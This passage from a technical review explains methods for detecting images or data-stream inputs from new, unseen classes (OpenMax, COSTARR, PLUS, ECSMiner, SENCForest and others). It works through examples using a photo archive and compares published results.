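On near classes, a different score performs best on each of the three networks. The Mahalanobis score is the best of the five on ViT-B/16 but little better than guessing on ResNet-50. The archive therefore can't pick a score from a published ranking unless the ranking was based on a similar network.

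### OpenMax

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) calls OpenMax the foundational work on adapting deep networks to unknown classes. OpenMax is a modified output layer from Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, and it relies on distances between sets of logits. A photograph of a hammerhead shark yields a high logit for "hammerhead", fairly high logits for other sharks and for whales, and low ones for baseballs. A picture of something else may also yield a high hammerhead logit, but without the rest of this pattern.

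The preparation uses only training pictures that the network labels correctly. For each class, OpenMax averages their logits into a mean activation vector. It then measures the distance from each picture to the mean of its class and fits a Weibull curve, which statisticians use to model extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. The curve turns any distance d into a probability that the picture is an outlier for that class:

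w = 1 − e^(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

The fit determines the three constants τ, λ and κ. The probability w is close to 0 at ordinary distances and approaches 1 beyond the most distant training pictures. Each class has its own curve because some classes vary much more than others.

When a new picture arrives, OpenMax reduces its ten highest logits. The class in rank i keeps this fraction of its logit:

retained fraction = 1 − w × (10 − i)/10

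The top class can lose up to 90% of its logit, and the tenth loses nothing. (The published algorithm has 1 − w where the accompanying text implies w. This is presumably a misprint, because using 1 − w would reduce the closest matches most.) OpenMax then adds up the amounts it removed and uses the total as the logit of an extra class, "unknown".

Suppose the two highest logits are 5 for automobile and 2 for airplane, and the others are too low to matter. The picture is far from the automobile mean, with w = 0.67, and fairly close to the airplane mean, with w = 0.125. The automobile logit is multiplied by 1 − 0.67 × 0.9 ≈ 0.4, and the airplane logit by 1 − 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.9.

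| Class | Original logit | Retained fraction | New logit | Original share | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 95% | 19% |
| Airplane | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 5% | 16% |
| Unknown | none | none | 3.0 + 0.2 = 3.2 | none | 65% |

OpenMax rejects the picture because "unknown" has the largest share. It also rejects a picture if the largest share falls below a threshold, since a new object sometimes produces the usual pattern of logits but with low values.

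Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a network with about 57% accuracy on ImageNet. The test set had 80,000 images: 50,000 of known classes, 15,000 from 360 classes that ImageNet's organisers had dropped, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look like nothing in particular but which other researchers had built to get a confident label. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than a threshold on the softmax share and 9,847 more than the plain network.

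The first of these gains is about 4% of the test set, and the fooling images make it hard to interpret. OpenMax was especially good at rejecting them, but an archive's members are unlikely to upload any. Bendale and Boult also found that OpenMax is unlikely to reject a new class that closely resembles a known one. Later researchers used OpenMax mainly as a baseline, as Chambers and colleagues did for DeepStreamCE. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz and colleagues, including Boult, concede that in experiments OpenMax did little better than a good closed-set classifier.

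### Features that the weights suppress

*COSTARR* offers an explanation for this weakness. The weights used to compute a class's logit are close to zero for features that matter only to other classes. Under Rabinowitz and colleagues' attenuation hypothesis, these small weights help the network tell the known classes apart but also remove evidence that an input belongs to none of them.

A hypothetical network has three features: wheels, a windscreen and a row of small windows, the last of which it learned for airplanes. Its weights for the automobile class are 1, 1 and 0.05, respectively.

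| Picture | Wheels | Windscreen | Row of windows | Automobile logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 |
| Bus | 3 | 1.8 | 4 | 3 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 5 |

The activations clearly differ, but the logits are identical. COSTARR therefore puts two lists side by side: the activations before weighting (3, 1.8 and 4 for the bus) and the same activations after weighting (3, 1.8 and 0.2). It compares this combined list with the average list for the predicted class by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they have the same proportions. The score is

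COSTARR score = λ × (1 + cosine)/2

where λ is the highest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A high COSTARR score means that the picture is familiar, so the detector rejects low ones. If the car in the table is the average car, its cosine is 1 and the bus's is 0.78. With λ = 0.8 for both, the car scores 0.80 and the bus 0.71.

Rabinowitz and colleagues interpret the score as an estimate of the probability that the input belongs to a known class and that the label is correct. An ordinary softmax share estimates only the probability that the label is correct, assuming the input belongs to a known class.

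COSTARR was tested on five ImageNet networks with four sets of unknown pictures. The main measure counts an answer as right if the system labels a known picture correctly or rejects an unknown one. The results below are for NINCO, a set of 5,879 pictures from 64 classes. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), NINCO's creators checked every picture by hand for objects from the known classes.

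| Network | Highest softmax share | Highest logit | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 64.1% | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 70.7% | 69.2% | 71.4% | 74.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 73.4% | 73.2% | 75.5% | 75.6% |
| ViT-H | 73.7% | 72.1% | 74.9% | 78.0% |
| Hiera-H | 74.4% | 72.3% | 75.8% | 78.8% |

PostMax, the previous leader, divides the highest logit by the overall size of the activations. COSTARR beat the next best method in all 20 combinations of network and test set, by 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points. Two other methods in the comparison, chosen because they ranked high on a public leaderboard for out-of-distribution detection, did worse on NINCO than the plain softmax share on every network.

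The evidence for the attenuation hypothesis is weaker than the evidence for the score. When Rabinowitz and colleagues removed parts of the method and used only the unweighted activations, performance on a threshold-free measure fell by 1.8 points for ResNet-50 on NINCO but by 0.3 points for Hiera-H. On Hiera-H, the newer network, most of the benefit seems to come from comparing the picture with its class average, whichever version of the activations is used.

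### Training on stand-in unknowns

All these scores work on a finished network. Outlier exposure changes the training instead. The developers collect pictures that belong to none of the known classes and train the network to be undecided about them:

loss = (cross-entropy on known pictures) + α × (cross-entropy on stand-ins, with equal shares as the target)

Cross-entropy is the usual training penalty for shares that differ from the target. With two classes, a frog picture used as a stand-in has a penalty of 1.55 when its shares are 95.3% and 4.7%, and the minimum penalty of 0.69 when both shares are 50%. The constant α controls how much the stand-ins count in training.

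If real unknowns resemble the stand-ins used in training, they should also get even softmax shares, and a threshold on the softmax share will catch them. The loss doesn't cover other kinds of unknowns, which is consistent with Hein and colleagues' finding that training on noise didn't help with unseen objects.

Li and colleagues trained a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, using small photographs of other objects as stand-ins for new classes. Detection improved on most test sets of new classes, but not on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that look nothing like photographs. The training also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced pictures of the known classes. This would be a serious problem for an archive with concept drift, because training the network to detect buses would make it less reliable on new kinds of car pictures.

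They also tested a related method, which adds an extra class for unknowns. Their network had keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and its extra class contained cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, into the extra class. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. To use this method, the archive would need examples that resemble each known class without belonging to it, such as buses and vans for "car". Choosing them would mean guessing what members will upload.

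### New classes that resemble known ones

Shin and Kim designed a method called PLUS for near classes. It produces a second number that can be added to any of the existing scores.

PLUS starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each class, PLUS selects the 16 directions that are most active on the training pictures. When a new picture arrives, PLUS measures its Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the predicted class along only those 16 directions, using that class's own covariance. It then expresses this distance and the existing score in standard deviations from the average known picture, and adds half the distance to the existing score. For example, a picture of a bus that is 1 standard deviation above average on the existing score and 3 on the distance gets 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5.

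Shin and Kim added PLUS to 18 scores on seven networks, and the AUROC for near classes rose in all 126 combinations. For the softmax score on ViT-B/16, it rose from 0.735 to 0.781. Several of the stronger combinations reached about 0.81. The choice of directions matters, because 16 random ones from the same dictionary gave essentially no improvement. On far classes, a few scores that were already very good became slightly worse.

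*ClusterMine* (2025) reports higher figures and claims the state of the art on near classes. Its method mines concepts from text and needs no class labels. Its AUROC is 0.860 on SSB, one of the two near test sets that Shin and Kim used, and 0.959 on a version of NINCO. The comparison isn't fair, because methods that match pictures with text rely on vision-language models, which were probably trained on most of the "new" classes.

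The test sets may also contain wrong labels. According to *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026), the hard version of SSB (SSB-hard) has 49,000 pictures from 980 categories, all taken from a larger edition of ImageNet. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite a finding that commonly used test sets from that edition, of which SSB-hard appears to be one, overlap with the known classes by more than 40%. If 40% of the "new" pictures really showed known classes, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.80, because it would correctly treat those pictures as known. ClusterMine's 0.860 suggests that the true share is lower, but wrong labels may still account for some of the apparent weakness on near classes.

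Other recent work supports the view that close resemblance is the main obstacle. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) describes a score that measures how much a network's predictions change when its weights are changed slightly. Because this score may fail when unknown inputs closely resemble known classes, the paper adds a second detection stage. *SmoothOperator* (2026), on telling very similar classes apart, points to evidence that good results depend more on how the network learned its features than on any special component for unknowns. If so, improving the network might help the archive more than improving the scoring formula.

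### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues think better formulas would still leave a basic problem unsolved. Distances in feature space show whether the activations are unusual, and logits show whether the network is undecided between its labels. The archive needs to know whether a picture comes from outside the known classes, and such a picture can produce ordinary activations and a clear choice of label.

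In their first group of experiments, on features, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the two overlapped almost completely in feature space, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. To find out how common this is, they trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of both known and new pictures, an advantage a real detector would not have. They used four ImageNet networks and several sets of new pictures, including ImageNet-OOD, which has 31,807 hand-selected pictures from 637 classes. Even this "oracle" couldn't separate the harder sets cleanly. The remaining error, which they call irreducible, was still above 5% on ImageNet-OOD for the largest model in the study, which was trained on pictures from across the internet.

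A second source of error is that most features are irrelevant to any particular new class. When Li and colleagues used pictures of the new classes to choose which directions in feature space to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on other sets. Nobody can choose the best directions in advance without knowing which new classes will arrive.

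In experiments, scores based on logits rated some known pictures as unfamiliar and some new ones as familiar. When an ImageNet picture contains several known objects, the network has low confidence in any one label. The scores separated these known pictures from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also so confident about new pictures of striped textures that the same scores did no better than chance. Across 14 networks and three sets of new pictures, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of known pictures missed an average of 66.5% of the new ones.

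Li and colleagues also reject several popular remedies. Combining features with logits doesn't help when a new class looks known in both. Ensembles measure how much several models disagree, but with enough training data the models come to agree, even though new classes still exist. Modelling the known data more accurately can even make detection worse. For example, if known inputs are numbers spread around 0 and new ones are spread equally widely around 2, an accurate model of the known numbers rates −2 as just as unusual as 2, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred on −10 rates every larger number as more unusual and gets 0.92. It does better because its centre happens to be on the opposite side of the known numbers from the new ones, which nobody could have arranged without knowing where the new ones were.

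*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports that, in 19 settings, a classifier trained on examples of the new inputs could recognise them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, while no detector fitted only to known inputs did as well. This supports the claim that networks often contain the information needed to recognise new inputs, but that a detector fitted only to known inputs has no way to find it.

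Some of the argument seems too strong, however. The error is irreducible only for a linear classifier on one layer of a given network. A more flexible classifier, or one that also used earlier layers, might do better. The claim that nobody can choose useful directions without seeing the new classes is also hard to reconcile with Shin and Kim's results, since PLUS chooses its directions from known pictures alone and improved every score they tried. But its gains were mostly a few percentage points, so most of the problem remains. An archive can expect a good score to catch many new pictures but miss some that any person would notice.

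### Setting the threshold

The staff have no pictures of classes the archive hasn't met, so they have to set the threshold with pictures of known classes. The usual method is to hold back some of these from training and score them. With 1,000 such pictures, the staff can put the threshold just below the 50th highest unfamiliarity score, which flags 5% of them. This sets the false-new rate but doesn't measure the missed-new rate. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) points out that the right threshold also depends on where the system operates and how distinct the classes are. Concept drift can also make the threshold outdated. If the staff set it in July, snow-covered cars may push the false-new rate well above 5% in January.

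Stand-in unknowns can give some idea of the missed-new rate. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose each method's threshold using 10,000 known pictures and 10,000 from OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. They then tested the threshold on other unknowns. Bendale and Boult suggest a similar use of sample unknown images to set OpenMax's constants. As with outlier exposure, the threshold will suit the real unknowns only if they are about as hard to detect as the stand-ins.

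The archive could also treat one of its own classes as unknown. For example, the staff would train a network without cats and count how many cats the detector flags as unfamiliar. They must remove the cats completely, including from any stored activations. Balachandran found a test on scanned documents in which memos were meant to be the new class but were still in the training data. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, worse than guessing, because it correctly scored memos as familiar. After he removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

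Even with a well-chosen threshold, precision falls when the new class is rare. Suppose that only 20 of the next 10,000 uploads show buses, and that the archive uses the detector from the earlier counts, which flags 80% of new pictures and 5% of known ones.

| True class | Uploads | Declared new |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 20 | 16 |
| Known class | 9,980 | 499 |
| Total | 10,000 | 515 |

Only 16 of the 515 alarms (3.1%) are correct, so the staff would look at about 32 pictures to find each bus. This is still far better than checking uploads at random, where 0.2% would show a bus. With the average missed-new rate that Li and colleagues measured for the softmax score, the detector would catch about 7 buses, and 1.4% of the alarms would be correct.

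A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but also misses more buses. To catch 16 buses and have half its alarms be right, the detector could flag at most 16 of the 9,980 known pictures, a false-new rate of 0.16%. None of the scores described above comes close to that on classes that resemble the known ones. Another way to find the 16 buses among the 515 alarms is to check which flagged pictures resemble one another.

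## How a group of outliers is recognised as a new class

The 16 buses among the archive's 515 flagged pictures look alike. The other 499 pictures have little in common. One is blurred, another is very dark, and a third shows a dog in a costume. Methods for data streams use this difference. They hold flagged inputs back for a while and declare a new class only when enough of them lie close together and far from the known classes.

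ECSMiner, the 2009 algorithm by Masud and colleagues, follows these steps explicitly. Each input is a row of numbers, such as the duration of a network connection and the number of bytes it carried. To apply it to the photo archive, suppose for now that a program describes each picture with a few numbers and gives similar objects similar numbers.

### Spheres around the known classes

ECSMiner divides the stream into chunks, each containing 2,000 inputs in the main tests. Once the staff have labelled every picture in a chunk, ECSMiner trains a model on it. The model can be a decision tree, which asks a series of yes/no questions about the numbers, or a nearest-neighbour classifier. ECSMiner keeps an ensemble of these models, with six in the main tests. After training a seventh, it tests all seven on the newest labelled chunk and drops the least accurate.

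Storing every chunk would take too much memory, so ECSMiner keeps a summary of each. It uses the k-means algorithm to divide the chunk into about 50 clusters of nearby points. For each cluster, it stores the number of members, the centre, the members' average distance from the centre, and the radius, which is the distance from the centre to the farthest member. It then discards the original data, along with any cluster of fewer than three members. In *Integrating Novel Class Detection with Classification for Concept-Drifting Data Streams*, the same group (Masud, Gao and colleagues, 2009) considered density-based clustering for MineClass, ECSMiner's forerunner, but rejected it because it would need all the raw data and its running time grows with the square of the number of data points.

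Each cluster is a sphere, and the 50 spheres together mark where the chunk's data lay. A class can span several spheres, so it doesn't have to be round. Cars, for example, may fill ten spheres in a long curve, and cats five in a clump.

A new picture is an outlier for one model if it lies outside all of that model's spheres. ECSMiner treats it as a possible member of a new class only if it is an outlier for all six models. Otherwise, the models vote on a known label immediately. This rule removes many false alarms. For example, a car covered in snow may lie outside every sphere of the models trained in summer, but it probably lies inside a sphere of a model from last January, if one is still in the ensemble.

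The same rule can also make the method miss a new class. A sphere extends to its farthest member, so a single unusual car can stretch the sphere over a region that contains buses. Those buses are immediately labelled "car" and never reach the later steps.

### The buffer and the cohesion score

Pictures that are outliers for all six models go into a buffer. ECSMiner searches the buffer for a new class at most once every q arrivals, where q is the minimum group size, set to 50 in the main tests. The search compares two average distances for each outlier x:

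D_out = average distance from x to its q nearest neighbours among the other outliers

D_known = average distance from x to its q nearest neighbours in the closest known class

The score is called the q-neighbourhood silhouette coefficient, or q-NSC:

q-NSC(x) = (D_known − D_out) / max(D_known, D_out)

An outlier's score lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the outlier is closer to other outliers than to any known class. Suppose a bus has an average distance of 6 from the nearest cars and 2 from the nearest outliers, most of which are also buses. Its score is (6 − 2)/6 = 0.67. A car photographed through a wet windscreen has an average distance of 2 from the nearest known cars and 3 from the nearest outliers, so its score is (2 − 3)/3 = −0.33.

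ECSMiner uses only the sign of the score. An outlier with distances of 10 and 9 (a score of 0.1) counts as much as one with distances of 10 and 1 (a score of 0.9), so a loose group can be accepted as a new class if it is far enough from the known classes. The score also doesn't show why the outliers resemble one another. Sixty overexposed photographs may be almost identical and far from every known class, but they wouldn't make a useful class for the archive.

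Computing the score for every outlier would be slow, so ECSMiner applies k-means to the buffer as well and scores whole clusters. With 200 outliers in the buffer, it makes five clusters. The distance from a cluster's centre to the nearest known centre replaces D_known, and the members' average distance from their own centre replaces D_out. Under some simplifying assumptions, Masud and colleagues show that this overstates or understates the score by at most (1 − score)/3. New classes usually score at least 0.9, which limits the error to 1/30, an amount the researchers call negligible. But the bound rises to a third as the score approaches zero, where a small error can change the sign.

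### The vote

Each model has its own spheres and therefore its own set of scores. A model votes for a new class if its positive clusters contain more than q outliers in total. ECSMiner declares a new class only if all six models vote for it. It then applies the new-class label to every outlier in the clusters that are positive for all six.

The count covers all positive clusters, so the outliers don't have to form a single group. If the buffer contains a cluster of 40 buses and another of 30 horses, the total of 70 exceeds 50 and every model can vote for a new class. ECSMiner labels all 70 pictures as new. It can tell buses from horses only after the staff's labels arrive and it trains a model on them.

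That model is in an ensemble with five older ones that were not trained on buses and may vote "car" when shown one. ECSMiner therefore ignores an older model's vote if a newer model labels the picture as a bus, the older model was not trained on that class, and the picture lies outside the older model's spheres.

### What waiting costs

A larger group is stronger evidence of a new class but takes longer to collect. If a picture reaches its decision deadline in the meantime, it gets a known label. It stays in the buffer until it is 2,000 uploads old, so it can still help to reveal a group, but its label can no longer be corrected. ECSMiner removes a picture earlier if the staff label it as a known class or if it is no longer an outlier under a newly trained model.

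The table shows the results of these rules when q is 50 and the deadline is 400 uploads. It assumes that buses arrive at regular intervals and that every bus is an outlier with a positive score.

| Share of buses | Uploads until the 51st bus | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 204 | ECSMiner declares all 51 new in time |
| 5% | 1,020 | It declares 20 new, but 31 already have a known label |
| 1% | 5,100 | It never declares a new class, because the buffer holds only about 20 buses at a time |

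At 5%, raising the deadline to 900 uploads would reduce the number of misfiled buses from 31 to 6, but a member might then wait 900 uploads for a picture to appear in a folder. Lowering q to 20 would reduce the number to 1, but 21 bad photographs that happen to look alike could then pass as a class.

After ECSMiner declares a new class, it removes the group from the buffer, so another 51 buses have to accumulate before it can declare the class again. This repeats until a model has learned buses. With a label delay of 1,000 uploads and chunks of 2,000, that takes between 1,000 and 3,000 uploads from the first bus.

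Masud and colleagues tested each setting on Forest Cover, a dataset describing patches of forest. Values of q between 20 and 100 worked best. Smaller values caused more false alarms, while larger ones made ECSMiner miss classes with too few members in a chunk. Using more than six models also raised the missed-new rate, since any one model can block the declaration of a new class.

### Results on network attacks and forests

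Forest Cover contains about 581,000 patches of seven forest types, each described by 54 numbers. The other real data set, KDD Cup 99, contains records of network connections that are either normal or one of 22 kinds of attack. Masud and colleagues used a version with about 490,000 connections and 34 numbers for each.

They knew of no other method that both classified a stream and detected new classes, so they built two baselines from OLINDDA, an earlier novelty detector, and an ordinary ensemble classifier. One baseline runs a separate OLINDDA model for each known class and declares an input new if all of them reject it. The other has a single OLINDDA model for all the known classes together. These are the results with decision trees:

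| Data | Method | Missed-new rate | False-new rate | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD Cup 99 | ECSMiner | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| KDD Cup 99 | OLINDDA, one per class | 13.2% | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| KDD Cup 99 | OLINDDA, single model | 96.9% | 0.03% | 6.7% |
| Forest Cover | ECSMiner | 0.2% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Forest Cover | OLINDDA, one per class | 30.7% | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Forest Cover | OLINDDA, single model | 70.1% | 0.2% | 8.5% |

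ECSMiner missed far fewer new-class inputs than either baseline on both data sets, but it raised more false alarms on Forest Cover. The single OLINDDA model adds each new class it finds to its definition of normal data, which becomes so broad that later new classes fall within it.

ECSMiner's results depend on the type of model. With nearest-neighbour classifiers instead of trees, its missed-new rate was 5.9% on KDD Cup 99 and 8.4% on Forest Cover, where the false-new rate fell to 1.3%. The results probably differ because the tree version compares an input only with the spheres in one branch of the tree, so fewer spheres can match it to a known class.

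Concept drift alone did not cause ECSMiner to raise false alarms in a test on artificial data. The stream contained two drifting classes and no new ones, and ECSMiner's false-new rate was 0.0%, compared with 2.4% and 1.1% for the OLINDDA baselines.

The comparison with OLINDDA is somewhat unfair, since OLINDDA was designed for a single known class and Masud and colleagues adapted it themselves. The test streams also favour ECSMiner. Forest Cover isn't naturally a stream, and they arranged it so that each chunk contained two or three classes and new ones appeared at random. A new class could easily make up more than an eighth of the inputs, which is roughly what ECSMiner needs to collect 51 members within a deadline of 400. Of the first 100,000 inputs, 12,226 belonged to new classes, and ECSMiner missed only 15 of them. In an archive where one upload in a hundred shows a bus, only about four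 buses would arrive within that deadline, too few for ECSMiner to recognise them as a new class.

Security researchers have long criticised KDD Cup 99 for its many duplicate records and for using traffic from a simulated network. Duplicates make a cohesion test easy to pass, because an attack made up of thousands of nearly identical connections forms a very tight cluster. Both data sets are much easier than photographs, in which the same object can look different each time.

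### OLINDDA and MINAS

Spinosa, de Carvalho and Gama describe OLINDDA in *Novelty detection with application to data streams* (2009) as an extension of one-class classification. OLINDDA repeatedly clusters the inputs that its current model doesn't explain and accepts a cluster if it is cohesive and representative enough to meet a validation criterion. ECSMiner instead tests whether outliers are closer to one another than to the known classes.

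Masud and colleagues attribute OLINDDA's misses to two assumptions. It assumes that one sphere can describe the normal data, which works badly if the known class has an irregular shape. It also assumes that a new class is at least as dense as the normal one. If cars typically lie 1 unit from their neighbours and buses 2 units from theirs, OLINDDA never recognises the buses as a new class, however many arrive. ECSMiner would recognise them as long as the cars are more than 2 units from the buses.

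*MINAS*, by de Faria, Carvalho and Gama, builds its initial model from several labelled classes instead of one. It uses this model to classify new inputs or mark them as unknown, and later turns groups of unknown inputs into "novelty patterns", which it adds to the model. It allows for several new classes, so buses and horses can become separate patterns where ECSMiner would label them both as new. A pattern has no name until someone looks at it, and a varied class could produce several patterns. The archive's staff might find one pattern for buses seen from the front and another for buses seen from the side.

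### SENCForest

ECSMiner relies on people to label each chunk eventually. Mu, Ting and Zhou (2016) dropped this requirement in *Classification under Streaming Emerging New Classes*. Their method, SENCForest, gets labels only for its initial training set and must classify every input immediately.

SENCForest consists of 100 random trees, each built from 200 training examples. The algorithm picks one of the numbers that describe the examples, such as length, and splits the examples into two groups at a random value between the lowest and the highest. It repeats this on each group until the groups are small. Unusual examples tend to end up alone after a few splits. If five examples have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the first split has a 16/19 (84%) chance of falling between 4 and 20, which separates the unusual value immediately.

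A group's path length is the number of cuts leading to it. SENCForest sorts the path lengths in each tree and splits them into a short and a long part where the standard deviations are most similar. Groups in the short part are anomaly regions. A new-class input will probably land in one of these, but so will an unusual member of a known class. SENCForest therefore draws a ball around the training examples in each anomaly region, centred on their average and reaching to the farthest one. If an input lands in an anomaly region but outside its ball, the tree labels it as new. Otherwise, the tree labels it with the most common known class in its region. The forest uses the label that most trees give.

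SENCForest puts inputs it labels "new" into a buffer, which held 250 inputs in most of the tests. When the buffer is full, SENCForest treats all the inputs in it as one new class and extends the trees. For each tree, it draws 200 inputs from the buffer, finds where they land and grows new branches there. The original examples are no longer available, so it uses copies of each region's centre instead.

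SENCForest never checks whether the 250 inputs resemble one another. It classifies each input as new or known separately and uses the group only to time the update. It can therefore flag an input as new without waiting for others, but it depends on a low false-new rate. Suppose one upload in a thousand shows a bus, and SENCForest flags every bus but also wrongly flags 1% of the other pictures. The buffer would fill after about 23,000 uploads, with roughly 23 buses and 227 cars, dogs, cats and airplanes. SENCForest would then learn all of them as the new class.

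The tests avoided this situation. The first 1,000 inputs of each stream came in equal proportions from two known classes and one new class. A second new class then appeared and made up a quarter of the next 1,500 inputs. Mu and colleagues ran ten such streams on each of five data sets: KDD Cup 99, Forest Cover, artificial points on a plane, phone-sensor records of human activities, and MNIST's handwritten digits.

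SENCForest had the highest F-measure for detecting the new classes on all five data sets. Its lead over ECSMiner was statistically significant on all but Forest Cover, even though ECSMiner received the true labels after a delay. Its lead over the other methods was also significant, except over LACU-SVM, which also learns from unlabelled data, on MNIST. However, Mu and colleagues programmed ECSMiner themselves from its description and used very different settings, with a minimum group size of 5 and chunks of 250, so the comparison doesn't show how well a carefully tuned ECSMiner would do.

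The researchers also tested SENCForest on a longer stream made from MNIST, with twelve periods and a new class in each. Because MNIST has only ten digits, some of these classes were returning after an absence. SENCForest limits its memory by starting another forest after every three new classes and retiring forests that no longer recognise anything in the stream. Its accuracy stayed good throughout without any new labels, and improved when the researchers supplied labels for half or all of the buffer. ECSMiner's accuracy kept falling.

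When two new classes appeared in the same period, SENCForest performed about as well as it did with one, but it treated them as a single class. Mu and colleagues suggest clustering the buffer before the update if the user needs to tell them apart. They leave concept drift to future work. This gap matters for the archive, where cars with new shapes could fill the buffer just as buses could.

### Scattered classes and close classes

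A cohesion test also fails if the examples of a new class differ too much from one another. Suppose users start uploading photographs of boats. Canoes, ferries and sailing boats might have an average distance of 7 from one another but only 5 from the known cars, which gives a q-NSC of (5 − 7)/7 = −0.29. ECSMiner would treat them like a collection of bad photographs. If there were many boats of each kind, each kind could form a tight cluster, so the problem is worst for a class that is both varied and rare.

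A new class that is close to a known one is hard to recognise, because its members may form a tight group without being far enough from the known class to count as separate. *AnyNovel*, a paper on recognising people's activities from sensor data, tests this case. Its method surrounds each known cluster with a margin for drift, so data just outside a cluster don't immediately count as new. A group outside all the margins must also be moving away from every known cluster, which the method checks by comparing the centre of the latest chunk with the centre of the data already in the buffer. The group must then be large and dense enough, and its centre must settle. If the buffer fills before the evidence is clear, the method labels the group "unknown" and refers it to a person for a label. This third outcome is useful when a wrong label would do serious harm, but someone has to be available to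 respond.

The tests on the OPPORTUNITY data set used recordings of four activities. In each test, the researchers left one activity out of the training data and used a different person's recordings for the stream. The rates below exclude readings that the method labelled unknown.

| New activity | Share of the stream | Missed-new rate | False-new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 5% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
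| Sitting | 24% | 21.5% | 3.2% |
| Walking | 26% | 82.8% | 4.3% |
| Standing | 46% | 12.2% | 56.8% |

People often pause while they walk, so the readings for walking and standing overlap. When walking was the new activity, the method classified most walking readings as a known activity. When standing was new, it detected most standing readings but also labelled more than half of the readings from known activities as new. Lying was the rarest activity and had the lowest false-new rate, probably because it is so distinct and because people usually stay lying down for a while, producing a run of similar readings.

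The movement test depends on each item in the stream following from the last, as sensor readings do. Members' uploads to the archive are unrelated to one another, so a shift between two chunks might only mean that the second happened to contain more dogs.

### Distances between raw pixels

So far, we have assumed that a program describes each picture with a few sensible numbers. The archive could use the pixel values instead, but distances between pixel values are a poor measure of whether two pictures show the same kind of object.

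A single row of six pixels shows the problem. The value 1 stands for a bright pixel and 0 for a dark one.

| Picture | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Bus on the left | 0 1 1 0 0 0 |
| Same bus, farther right | 0 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Empty road | 0 0 0 0 0 0 |

The first two pictures differ in four pixels, so the distance between them is √4 = 2. The first and third differ in two, so the distance is √2 ≈ 1.41. The bus is therefore closer to an empty road than to the same bus in a different position. If these distances were typical and the archive had "empty road" as a known class, the bus's q-NSC would be (1.41 − 2)/2 = −0.29, and more pictures of buses would not help. In a real photograph, the background and lighting can change far more pixels than the object does, so a cluster of similar pixel values may contain pictures taken in snow rather than pictures of one class.

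The SENCForest experiments provide only weak evidence about how well pixel distances work. Mu and colleagues report that ECSMiner performed poorly on MNIST, where each input is 784 pixel values, but it also performed poorly on their artificial data, where each input is only two numbers, so pixel distances may not be the reason. SENCForest did well on the same digits, perhaps because its trees cut on one pixel at a time and use distances only for the balls they fit around training data. MNIST digits are also centred, similar in size and on a plain background, unlike almost anything that the archive's members upload.

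More recent methods look for clusters in a trained network's activations rather than in the pixels, because the activations usually change much less when an object, such as a bus, moves across an image.

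## Finding new classes through a network's inner activations

The archive can train a network to produce a feature space in which each known class is compact, then run a clustering method there. Or it can leave its deployed classifier unchanged and look for unusual values among the activations the classifier already computes. Training lets the developers shape the groups, but only with pictures of known classes, so buses may still end up scattered or mixed in with the cars. The deployed classifier needs no further training, but it may never have learned a feature that distinguishes buses.

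### Features from a denoising autoencoder

In *Unsupervised Deep Embedding for Novel Class Detection over Data Stream*, Mustafa, Ayoade and colleagues (2017) used a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to compress inputs corrupted by random noise and then rebuild the clean versions. They believed they were the first to combine deep learning with new-class detection in data streams.

Their training loss compares each number x_k of the clean input, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with the rebuilt number x'_k:

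loss = −Σ [x_k log x'_k + (1 − x_k) log(1 − x'_k)]

If the true value is 1, reconstructing it as 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and reconstructing it as 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The autoencoder has two hidden layers. The second is about a fifth the size of the input, so it reduces a Forest Cover record from 54 numbers to 12. The autoencoder learns its weights from the first part of the stream and never changes them.

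From there the method largely follows ECSMiner, using its spheres, buffer and q-NSC score, but it measures every distance between compressed inputs.

| Data | ECSMiner, missed-new / false-new | With the autoencoder, missed-new / false-new |
|---|---|---|
| Network packets | 25.1% / 26.7% | 1.5% / 1.0% |
| System calls | 23.6% / 34.9% | 1.3% / 1.0% |
| Forest Cover | 4.4% / 4.6% | 1.1% / 1.8% |
| Film reviews, by author | 29.1% / 0.01% | 1.0% / 0.01% |

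The gains are largest on the packets and system calls, which have about 6,000 numbers per record, and distances tend to become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. But none of the seven data sets contains images. The false-new rate is exactly 1.01% on three of them, two from attacks on a web server and one from activity sensors, which is an unlikely coincidence. The results also depend heavily on settings a user would have to choose before any new class arrives. On one artificial data set, replacing the loss above with a squared error raised the false-new rate of a one-layer version from 5% to 70%. On the same data, raising the variance of the noise from 0.9 to 1.1 cut the missed-new rate from 42% to 2%.

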